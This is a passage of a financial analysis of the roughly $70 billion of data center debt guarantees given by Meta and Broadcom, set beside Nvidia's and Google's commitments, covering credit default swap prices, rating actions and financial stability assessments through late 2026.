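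Lenders to Meta's campuses have more reason to worry about how long they depend on one company. Schmedders cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, that the Louisiana project has $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments due. That is enough while Meta pays the rent. If Meta left and the next tenant paid 11% less, the cash would no longer cover the payments, and bondholders would depend on Meta's guarantee to make up the difference. Meta's last chance to leave is in 2045, and its finances are hard to predict that far ahead.

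Owning the bonds of both campuses doesn't spread this risk much. Schmedders notes that when S&P lowered its outlook on Meta, it did the same for both borrowers. An investor who also owns Meta's ordinary bonds is even more exposed to the company.

Broadcom's lenders face a shorter but sharper risk. A severe slump could leave Anthropic unable to pay, flood the market with used chips and cut Broadcom's sales within the same few months. Repayment makes Big Sky safer each year, as its supporters say, but it doesn't make Broadcom safer if Broadcom keeps issuing new guarantees. If Broadcom signed a $29 billion guarantee every year and each one shrank evenly to zero over five years, its total exposure would climb to $87 billion and stay near that level while it kept signing.

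## How have bond prices and credit ratings moved since August 2026?

The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt rose by about three quarters between late July and late November 2026, and Meta's and Broadcom's debt also became more expensive to insure. Most of the increase seems to reflect a wider retreat from AI debt, because insurance costs also rose for companies with no part in the $70 billion of guarantees. In November, Moody's and S&P both became more cautious about Nvidia, mainly because of turmoil in its leadership. Broadcom's guarantees seem to have worried investors most. It is very unlikely that any of the guarantees has been called.

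### What the price of insurance measures

A credit default swap (CDS) insures a lender against a borrower's default, and its price is quoted in basis points a year. At 100 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. Traders often convert a five-year price into a probability of default, usually by assuming that lenders would recover 40% of their money:

```
five-year default probability = 1 − e^(−5 × yearly price ÷ 0.6)
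```

The table applies this formula to prices from around 20 October, most of them reported by Wallstreetcn.

| Company | Yearly price (basis points) | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 101 | 8% |
| Meta | 108 | 9% |
| Broadcom | about 150 (estimate) | 12% |
| SpaceX | 226 | 17% |
| Oracle | 322 | 24% |
| CoreWeave | about 1,090 | 60% |

The estimate for Broadcom is back-calculated from the 12% default probability in *Credit Default Swaps for Oracle, Broadcom, and Nvidia continue to widen out* (Mark, 2026). This post on a markets blog is a weak source, but its probabilities for Nvidia (about 8%) and Oracle (23%) closely match those calculated from published prices.

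Implied probabilities are usually well above the real chance of default, because sellers of insurance want to be paid for taking the risk. Demand for hedges can also raise prices. According to Morgan Stanley figures in the Wallstreetcn article, weekly trading in CDS on seven large technology companies, including all three guarantors, grew from less than $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. Some of the new buyers were stock fund managers who wanted protection against a fall in technology shares. A CDS can be cheaper than a put option when share prices are volatile. Their purchases can push up the price of insuring Nvidia's debt even if nobody thinks Nvidia is more likely to default.

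The price of a CDS is also an indirect measure of worry about a guarantee. A CDS on Meta covers Meta's own debt, not Beignet's bonds, so its price reflects the Louisiana guarantee only to the extent that paying it might weaken Meta. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence thinks AI companies' complicated financial ties have added a "complexity premium" to prices. The guarantees probably contribute to that premium, but nobody has measured how much.

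The supply of new bonds also affects their yields. In September, portfolio managers told Reuters that they weren't worried about hyperscalers defaulting, but wanted higher yields because so many new bonds were coming and they couldn't predict how many more would follow (*Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. Many funds limit how much they lend to one company or industry, so they may want a higher yield to buy more, even from a borrower they trust.

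### Broadcom's August fall

Broadcom's shares fell before Bloomberg published its report on 15 August. They dropped almost 6%, to below $400, in the three days after Bank of America lowered its view of Broadcom's bonds on the 11th, leaving them more than 20% below their June peak, according to 虎嗅网's *博通暴跌20%，市场在怕什么？* (2026).

The Big Sky guarantee alone can't explain a fall of that size. Broadcom was worth about $2 trillion, so 6% was roughly $120 billion, or four times the most it could pay under that guarantee. Shareholders may have worried about the much larger guarantees that could follow, or about future sales if customers can't buy chips without Broadcom's help. Some of the fall may have been unrelated to financing.

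CDS investors were nervous about Broadcom even earlier. The price of insuring its debt reached a record in late July, at about the same time as the prices for Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX. By October it was probably the most expensive of the three guarantors to insure. This is consistent with the size of its guarantees, since it was arranging its second large one for Anthropic that month. But Broadcom also had $66.7 billion of ordinary borrowings and much less cash than Nvidia, so lenders would probably have charged it more than Nvidia even without the guarantees.

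虎嗅网 reports that S&P might lower Broadcom's rating if the platform keeps growing. Moody's had made a similar point about the number of deals, so the rating seems to depend more on the deals Broadcom signs next than on Big Sky.

### Meta and its two campuses

Meta's CDS price rose to 108 basis points in October, at or near its highest ever. Later that month, Meta disclosed that it was considering raising "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years and described the financing environment as increasingly challenging. Wallstreetcn reported that Meta's spending commitments had grown from about $700 billion in July to about $825 billion. This increase of about $125 billion was three times the $41 billion of guarantees on its Louisiana and El Paso campuses, so lenders had larger commitments than the guarantees to worry about.

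On 4 November, Meta began its first sale of bonds in euros, which Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026) called a test for the technology sector. Investors placed a record volume of orders, so Meta could still borrow easily, but it paid 1.4 times what Alphabet had paid, according to Ehsan's *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (2026). The guarantees might explain some of the difference, but so might Meta's spending plans.

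The bonds of Meta's campuses are harder to follow than Meta's own. In July, when the El Paso bonds were on sale, John Aylward, chief investment officer of the credit manager Sona, said they were priced like bonds rated B-, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026). They were actually rated A+, 11 notches higher.

If Aylward was right, buyers either thought the rating was badly wrong or wanted extra yield for reasons other than default risk. The second explanation seems more likely. The bonds were complicated and don't mature until 2048, investors were selling hyperscalers' other bonds at the time, and Meta's guarantee evidently didn't remove any of these concerns.

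There is less evidence about the prices of Beignet's bonds. PIMCO could have made many of its profitable sales long before August, so they are weak evidence of recent prices. S&P lowered its outlook on both borrowers when it lowered Meta's. That must have been after the El Paso sale, because Sopaipilla had no bonds to rate before then. The A+ ratings didn't change, since an outlook is a view of where a rating may go.

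### Nvidia before and after Huang's resignation

Nvidia's CDS provides the clearest record, because several prices can be matched to events.

| Date in 2026 | Price (basis points) | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 82 at its highest | Press reports of guarantee talks with OpenAI |
| 28 August | about 83 | Nvidia had disclosed the $105 billion Ohio guarantees |
| 20 October | 101 | CDS on several AI companies were at or near records |
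| 11 November | about 141 | Jensen Huang resigned the next day |
| 18 November | 121 | Moody's lowered its outlook |
| 20 November | 145 | Huang was still out of office |
| 24 November | 143 | The board had reinstated Huang the day before |
| 25 November | New record | S&P warned of a downgrade |

The July jump is the best evidence that guarantees can move the price. Nvidia was reportedly discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio project, and its CDS rose by as much as 14 basis points in a day, according to 龙 in *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*. That was the largest intraday rise since the contract began trading actively in November 2025. But there were also reports that day of talks to finance $350 billion of chips for OpenAI, so the guarantee may not have caused the whole move.

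More surprisingly, the price ended August almost where it had been in late July, even though Nvidia announced its $500 billion plan, Bloomberg reported on the $70 billion, and Nvidia disclosed the Ohio guarantees that month. The August figure comes from another blog post, *Nvidia is the lender because banks will not do it alone* (Mark, 2026). If it is right, investors had probably priced in the guarantees already. The $105 billion Nvidia disclosed was less than half the amount in the July reports, although it covered only the first part of the campus.

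The price then rose by about 58 basis points before Huang resigned on 12 November, so his resignation can't have caused the rise unless rumors about him were already affecting the market. In the week after he left, the price fell by about 20 basis points, but it was back at 145 two days later. Traders thought Nvidia might borrow less without him, according to 凤凰网's *什么信号？穆迪下调英伟达评级展望* (2026). That suggests some lenders saw Huang's appetite for big financing deals as a risk in itself.

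Shareholders took the opposite view. 财联社 reported that Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% in a day when the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, while its CDS barely moved. Shareholders, unlike lenders, gain if Nvidia's support for its customers produces more sales.

### The rating warnings

Moody's changed its outlook on Nvidia from positive to stable on 18 November and kept the rating at Aa1, its second-highest. It cited Huang's resignation and the lack of a formal succession plan. It also mentioned a government investigation into the events behind the resignation and possible new limits on exports of advanced chips.

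Raj Joshi of Moody's said Huang's departure made Nvidia's business strategy and financial policy uncertain, and that the company's growth depended on a large network of relationships in the AI industry. Nvidia maintains that network partly through guarantees. Moody's still expected Nvidia to have far more cash than debt.

A week later, on 25 November, S&P went further and put Nvidia's AA rating on "CreditWatch negative", which means a downgrade is likely. It said it might cut the rating by one notch within 90 days. S&P thought Huang's departure and return had exposed weaknesses in the board's independence, oversight and succession planning, and said that "board members may have compromised their independence" (quoted in Morales, *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade*, 2026). Nvidia's shares fell more than 7% that day, according to trend.at's *S&P droht Nvidia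 nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026).

S&P gave governance as its reason, not the $105 billion. But the two are connected, because a board that can't stand up to its chief executive is less likely to refuse a guarantee he wants to give.

A one-notch cut would leave Nvidia at AA-, six notches above the lowest investment-grade rating, so the Ohio guarantees would be worth nearly as much to lenders as before. S&P's one-notch estimate was conditional on no investigation or new revelation damaging Nvidia's reputation or business.

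### How much was the whole market?

The debt of Oracle and SpaceX became much more expensive to insure, although neither company gave any of the $70 billion of guarantees. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose 66%, from 215 basis points on 27 July to 356 on 24 November, compared with a 74% rise for Nvidia. The cost for SpaceX doubled between late June and October. Both companies were borrowing heavily to build AI infrastructure, and SpaceX was trying to raise $40 billion to buy Nvidia's chips. These comparisons suggest that the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt would have risen a good deal even if Nvidia had guaranteed nothing.

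Bond prices and credit ratings don't show that the guarantees were harmless. Investors had also been buying insurance on companies with financial links to OpenAI, including Oracle, so worry about one company's promises can make it more expensive to insure others. Nick Ferres, chief investment officer of Vantage Point Asset Management, said the credit market had been pricing in hyperscalers' circular financing and off-balance-sheet commitments all along.

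Corporate bonds as a whole fell much less, so investors were mostly avoiding AI debt. In late October the average spread on investment-grade bonds worldwide reached 129 basis points, the widest since May 2025. AI borrowing, higher oil prices and political turmoil in France all contributed. But the US average was only 87 basis points, below its ten-year average of about 109. In late November, CDS on Nvidia, Oracle and Alphabet were all setting records, but an index of CDS on investment-grade companies was still below its March peak.

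John Lloyd of Janus Henderson, who had thought the August worries were overdone, expected close to $1 trillion of AI debt in 2027 but still thought the market could absorb it, with some turbulence. DoubleLine's managers had criticized the guarantees and Nvidia's plan in August, but by late November Robert Cohen of DoubleLine was willing to buy. He said AI debt had become cheap enough to reflect its risks.

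### CoreWeave without a strong backer

CoreWeave's notes due in 2031 reached distressed levels in October. They yielded 968 basis points more than US Treasuries on 13 October and about 1,021 more the next day, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Investors generally call a bond distressed once this spread reaches 1,000. On 25 November, the price of credit default swaps on CoreWeave, which insure against its default, rose to 1,534 basis points. This is more than ten times the price for Nvidia and implies a 72% chance that CoreWeave will default within five years.

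Nolan points out that above about 1,000 basis points, the price also depends heavily on how much lenders expect to recover after a default. The formula's assumed 40% recovery rate therefore matters much more for CoreWeave than for Meta, and makes the 72% less precise than it looks.

CoreWeave's debt also shows how much a strong company's promise is worth to lenders. No particular asset or customer backs its distressed notes. In March, however, it borrowed against a contract with an investment-grade customer, reportedly Meta. That loan was rated A3, well within investment grade, and the lenders advanced 90% of the cost. In August they advanced only 70% on a loan that relied on weaker customers, a group that includes Anthropic and OpenAI.

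### Has anyone had to pay?

Meta's leases don't start until 2028 in El Paso and 2029 in Louisiana, so it can't yet have declined to renew them. Broadcom would have to pay only if Anthropic defaulted on its rent. The first racks came into the deal after June, and in October lenders agreed to finance a second, larger batch for the same customer with Broadcom's support. They would have been very unlikely to do that if Anthropic had just stopped paying for the first batch.

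Nvidia's Ohio guarantees can't be called before 2028 either. Its older guarantees of cloud companies' rent could be called sooner. These are worth at most $3.5 billion and aren't part of the $70 billion, but the cloud companies they cover are in the same business as CoreWeave.

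## What does the $70 billion leave out?

The $70 billion leaves out roughly three quarters of the guarantees that large technology and chip companies had given by the end of August 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had guaranteed $43.8 billion of other companies' data center rent, slightly more than Meta's share of the $70 billion, and Nvidia's guarantees were larger than Alphabet's. The press also reported totals of $1.65 trillion to $3 trillion, but these consist mostly of leases and purchase contracts. Central banks worry that losses on AI debt could spread through funds, insurers and banks, but the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England consider their own banking systems resilient.

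### Google's guarantees of other companies' rent

Alphabet disclosed the $43.8 billion in late July as a "notional value", meaning the face amount of its promises to pay if data center tenants default. The figure was $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025, according to Longport. Google wants companies such as Anthropic to use its TPUs instead of Nvidia's chips, and developers can borrow more cheaply to build for those companies if Google backs the rent.

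Like Nvidia's older guarantees, these cover rent, which may be why Bloomberg left them out. A tenant's default triggers both Google's guarantees and Broadcom's, so the distinction matters less to a lender than it might seem.

One of the newest guarantees is for a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, where TeraWulf is building three data centers for Anthropic on the site of an old aluminum smelter. Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to lease them for 20 years for about $19 billion (Chen 2026, *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B*). Google agreed to back the rent on 4 November, too late to be included in the $43.8 billion.

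*Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the form of the agreement that TeraWulf filed with the SEC. Anthropic starts paying rent as TeraWulf delivers each data hall, from late 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. The rent averages about $950 million a year. If Anthropic defaulted after five years, about $14 billion of rent would remain. Google would lose little if it took over the leases and needed the space. If the space was worth only half the rent, Google would lose about $475 million a year, or about $7 billion if it stayed until the leases ended.

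Google might not have to back the leases for that long. Brinsa writes that for the first six years, Google must keep backing a lease if the TPUs installed at the site can draw at least 50% of the electricity set aside for Anthropic's computers. This suggests that Google could stop earlier if Anthropic mostly used other chips there, and that it has more freedom after six years. The $19 billion therefore probably overstates Google's firm commitment.

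TeraWulf is preparing to sell about $5 billion of bonds to pay for the campus and will add about $1 billion of its own money (Faisal, 2026, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*). At the 7.75% interest rate on its 2025 bonds, repaying $5 billion within six years would take about $1.07 billion a year, which is more than the average rent even before the cost of running the campus. Bondholders will therefore still depend on Anthropic, or on Google choosing to stay, after the six years.

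Google's support also ends if Anthropic gets an investment-grade rating, much as Nvidia's support in Ohio ends if OpenAI's rating rises far enough.

The Kentucky bonds will be high-yield, or below investment grade, even though Google guarantees the rent. Construction risk may be part of the reason. Anthropic owes no rent on a data hall until TeraWulf delivers it, so a long delay could leave bondholders with no rent for Google to guarantee. TeraWulf is too small to absorb such a delay easily. According to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026), its shares were worth about $5.8 billion in early November, hardly more than the bonds it plans to sell.

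Alphabet has also guaranteed other companies' orders of power equipment with long delivery times, for projects that will sell electricity to Google. The most it could have had to pay under these guarantees was $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to its accounts for that year. The guarantees were due to end by August 2026. Alphabet described their fair value as "not material", so it had almost nothing to record as a liability.

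### How many guarantees are there altogether?

Moody's counted $137 billion of guarantees at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in September 2026, up from $51 billion the year before, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). Alphabet's rent guarantees and Meta's Louisiana guarantee account for about $72 billion of that, or $85 billion if Moody's also included El Paso. That leaves at least $50 billion of guarantees that got little attention in August.

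Moody's $70 billion count excludes Broadcom and Nvidia. Adding Broadcom's $29 billion and Nvidia's $108.5 billion brings the total to about $275 billion, almost four times as much. This is a rough maximum, because the companies report on different dates and their guarantees won't all peak at the same time. The total is also out of date, because it excludes Google's Kentucky agreement and Broadcom's October deal.

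The $70 billion also understates how much depends on Anthropic. Broadcom's two guarantees probably come to about $71 billion. Google's Kentucky agreement adds up to $19 billion, for a total of about $90 billion, excluding any of Google's older guarantees for buildings that Anthropic uses. Anthropic's share sale in November should make a default less likely in the next few years.

### The trillion-dollar totals

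In July, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a much larger figure for "hidden debt", which Ma (2026) reported in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever*. Moody's and the Federal Reserve later published larger figures, and Lichtenberg covered the Fed's. The table compares these figures with the $70 billion.

| Total | Who counted it | Companies | Obligations counted | Date | Reported by |
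|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | Bloomberg | Meta and Broadcom | Guarantees on three deals | August 2026 | Al Bayan |
| $662 billion | Moody's | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Data center leases that have not begun | End of 2025 | All-Weather Media |
| $1.65 trillion | Nikkei | Five US technology giants | Obligations off the balance sheet, such as leases and long-term purchases of chips and servers | July 2026 | Ma |
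| About $2.8 trillion | Moody's | Same five as for $662 billion | Leases that have not begun, purchase commitments and guarantees | September 2026 | All-Weather Media |
| More than $3 trillion | Federal Reserve | Those five plus Broadcom and Nvidia | Leases that have not begun, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | November 2026, with company data to mid-2026 | Lichtenberg |

A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't want delivery. Some of these contracts are for electricity.

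Moody's $662 billion total includes only leases, while its $2.8 trillion total, from nine months later, adds two other kinds of obligation. The difference therefore doesn't show that the companies' obligations quadrupled in that time. The next table compares totals for the same kinds of obligation.

| Moody's count for the five companies | 2025 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not begun | $662 billion | about $1.09 trillion | 1.6 times |
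| Purchase commitments | $528 billion | $1.57 trillion | 3 times |
| Guarantees | $51 billion | $137 billion | 2.7 times |
| Total | $1.24 trillion | about $2.8 trillion | 2.3 times |

The $1.09 trillion is the $2.8 trillion minus the other two amounts. All-Weather Media reports only that leases exceeded $1 trillion. Ma reports another Moody's figure that fits the trend, more than $820 billion for data centers under construction in July.

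More than half of Moody's $2.8 trillion September total is purchases, and only about 5% is guarantees. Using the total to measure guarantees overstates them about twentyfold.

### Why the totals can't be ranked

Estimates differ even for the debt that companies do record. Nikkei compared its $1.65 trillion with $1.35 trillion of debt on the five companies' books. The Fed put recorded debt at a little over $800 billion, even though it covered seven companies. Nikkei probably included other recorded obligations, such as leases that had already begun.

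The hidden obligations differ more, because a company gets something different in return for each. In an invented example, a company has $10 billion of each kind. The last column assumes the asset turns out to be worth half of what the company has guaranteed or must pay for it.

| $10 billion of | Cash the company pays if demand holds up | What it gets | Its loss if the asset is worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
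| Lease payments | $10 billion over 15 years | Use of a building | $5 billion |
| Purchase contracts | $10 billion on delivery | Chips or electricity | $5 billion |
| Guarantees | Nothing | More sales, cheaper rent or another benefit | $5 billion if the tenant leaves or defaults, otherwise nothing |

If demand holds up, the company pays $20 billion for buildings, chips and electricity that it can use to earn money, and the guarantees cost it nothing. In a slump, it could lose $15 billion. The $30 billion total is neither the cash the company expects to pay nor the amount it is likely to lose.

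The obligations also fall due at different times, from purchase commitments that may be due next year to rent that can stretch over decades. At 5.5% interest, the 15 years of rent in the example would be worth only about $6.7 billion on the day the lease began. The Fed doesn't discount future payments this way, and it warns that its figures for these obligations are "not directly comparable" with debt.

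The BIS takes a different view of ventures in which a technology company leases a data center, owns a minority stake and may guarantee some of the debt. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they are economically similar to debt. That description fits Meta's two campuses well, since Meta bears most of any fall in their value, but it fits an order for chips much less well, because a company that doesn't need the chips may still be able to resell them.

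The totals also overlap because Moody's five companies are all among the Fed's seven. Adding $2.8 trillion to $3 trillion would count most of the leases and contracts twice.

The difference between the Fed's figure and Moody's count isn't a reliable estimate for Broadcom and Nvidia, either, because the Fed's "more than $3 trillion" is a minimum and the dates don't match. Nvidia alone had about $530 billion of commitments and guarantees in August. Adding those to Moody's count gives more than $3.3 trillion, which is consistent with the Fed's figure.

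### How one site can count twice

Anthropic owes TeraWulf about $19 billion of rent for a campus in Kentucky, and Google has guaranteed it. TeraWulf plans to sell about $5 billion of bonds and repay them from that rent. Anthropic and Google together would pay at most about $19 billion, because TeraWulf can't collect the same rent from both. Adding Anthropic's lease, Google's guarantee and TeraWulf's bonds would give $43 billion, but that total counts the rent twice and then counts the $5 billion that comes out of it again.

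The Fed and Moody's avoid this double counting because they don't cover Anthropic. But if Google had guaranteed a lease for Oracle, the same rent could appear in both Oracle's leases and Google's guarantees.

Meta's Louisiana campus can appear twice in Meta's figures. The first four years of rent, $12.31 billion, count as leases that have not begun, and the $28 billion threshold counts as a guarantee. Together they come to $40.3 billion, but Meta would pay at most about $37 billion if it left in 2033 and the threshold fell as assumed earlier. If it stayed for 20 years at the initial rent, it would pay about $62 billion, all of it rent.

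Purchase commitments can overlap along a supply chain. If Microsoft commits to buying servers and Nvidia commits to buying memory for the chips inside them, a seven-company total may count both contracts. Each company does owe its own supplier, but the total overstates the value of the equipment that will be built.

### Who holds the debt

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) hold much of the riskier debt from data center deals, according to the Fed's November report. This riskier debt probably includes Broadcom's junior notes and the planned Kentucky bonds, but it doesn't include the A+ bonds of Meta's campuses.

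The largest US bank groups also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the businesses that build and finance AI infrastructure, including large technology firms, developers, SPVs, private-credit funds and electric utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure isn't an estimate of losses, and much of it may be lending to companies that would survive a slump in AI.

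The Fed put outstanding public debt for AI infrastructure at more than $1.1 trillion in October, plus an unknown amount of private lending. The $70 billion is about 6% of that public debt. Losing half of the $70 billion would hurt Broadcom badly, but that loss alone seems too small to threaten the banking system.

Ordinary bond investors, such as a pension fund that buys the whole bond market, also lend much more to AI companies than they used to. Lichtenberg reports, using the Fed's figures, that borrowers building AI infrastructure accounted for about 31% of investment-grade bonds sold by US nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that hyperscalers issued nearly 10% of investment-grade corporate bonds worldwide, up from 0.5% in 2024, according to The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade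 Bond Market* (2026), an AI-assisted news article. The IMF's percentage is much lower because it counted fewer borrowers and a wider market.

### How losses could spread

The BIS analysis names three ways trouble could spread from these deals: an SPV may be unable to refinance its debt, private lenders may pull back at the same time, or guarantees may fall due.

Refinancing is a smaller problem for the $70 billion than for some other AI debt, because the Big Sky lenders and Meta's bondholders are repaid in stages. TeraWulf's $3.2 billion of bonds for its New York campus fall due in 2030, as 智东西 notes. If lenders are wary of AI by then, TeraWulf could struggle to refinance them even if its tenant is paying on time.

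Private lenders were already under some pressure in 2026. Business development companies' prices had fallen, and some funds were still limiting withdrawals, according to 樊志菁's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), which summarizes the Fed's report. A fund that faces withdrawals has less money for new loans and may have to sell some of its assets. Other holders of similar debt could then record losses too, even if every tenant was still paying rent. Banks are also involved because they provide credit lines to the vehicles that own data centers, as the BIS points out.

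Life insurers are probably less likely to sell in a hurry, since many of the payments they owe are decades away. But the Fed found that their leverage remained high by historical standards, so they have less room to absorb losses.

Fed Governor Michael Barr was more worried about hedge funds. They have borrowed heavily, and a sharp fall in AI shares could force them to sell, which would push prices down further and cause more selling. In a speech on 16 November, Lichtenberg reports, Barr said complicated financing could make such a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which companies are exposed may sell the debt of all of them.

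The IMF focused on companies that finance their own customers. It examined 14 deals since 2023 in which weaker AI companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. In return, they committed to about $1.4 trillion of future purchases. Even if they spent all of that funding on the purchases, they would still need about $450 billion more from customers or new investors. If one of them failed, its backer could lose both an investment and a large customer. Broadcom has the same wrong-way risk with Anthropic, on a much smaller scale.

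These arrangements also make it harder to tell how much real demand there is. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) makes this point about circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's chips. The sale is real, but it doesn't show that anyone else wants to pay for what the chips produce.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that this makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to another. Higher interest rates had also left some households and governments less able to absorb a shock, so the Bank thought several problems could occur at once.

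### Why officials are not more alarmed

Expectations of AI companies' earnings had already swung repeatedly since July, and higher interest rates and war in the Middle East had also unsettled investors. The Bank of England found that the effects across markets had been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient. This is useful evidence, but no large AI borrower had failed, and the guarantees in the $70 billion hadn't yet been called on.

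EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that Barr was less concerned about direct losses because the debt behind the AI boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. He also said the large cloud companies' cumulative spending and borrowing had not yet passed the totals that telecom companies reached in their boom. That comparison will become less reassuring if the cloud companies keep borrowing at their 2026 pace.

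The IMF found that the companies had strong main businesses and enough cash to protect them. The five largest hyperscalers paid nearly $6 billion in interest in the second quarter, more than double a year earlier, but their earnings still covered it comfortably. In July, Moody's saw no imminent risk to the hyperscalers' investment-grade ratings, according to Ma.

Market professionals were more nervous. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 of them in September and October about the main threats to financial stability, 87% named AI, up from 50% of 20 people in the spring. The groups were small, and people can name a threat without expecting a crisis. Some were worried about AI share prices, which could fall sharply without any tenant missing its rent.

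Officials still can't see all of the lending. Fed Governor Lisa Cook said on 1 October that private credit did not appear to pose additional risks to the financial system at the moment, but that more information about the market was needed (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). The Fed's annual stress test checks whether the largest banks could survive a severe downturn, but it doesn't cover the bond funds and life insurers that hold much of the riskier AI debt.
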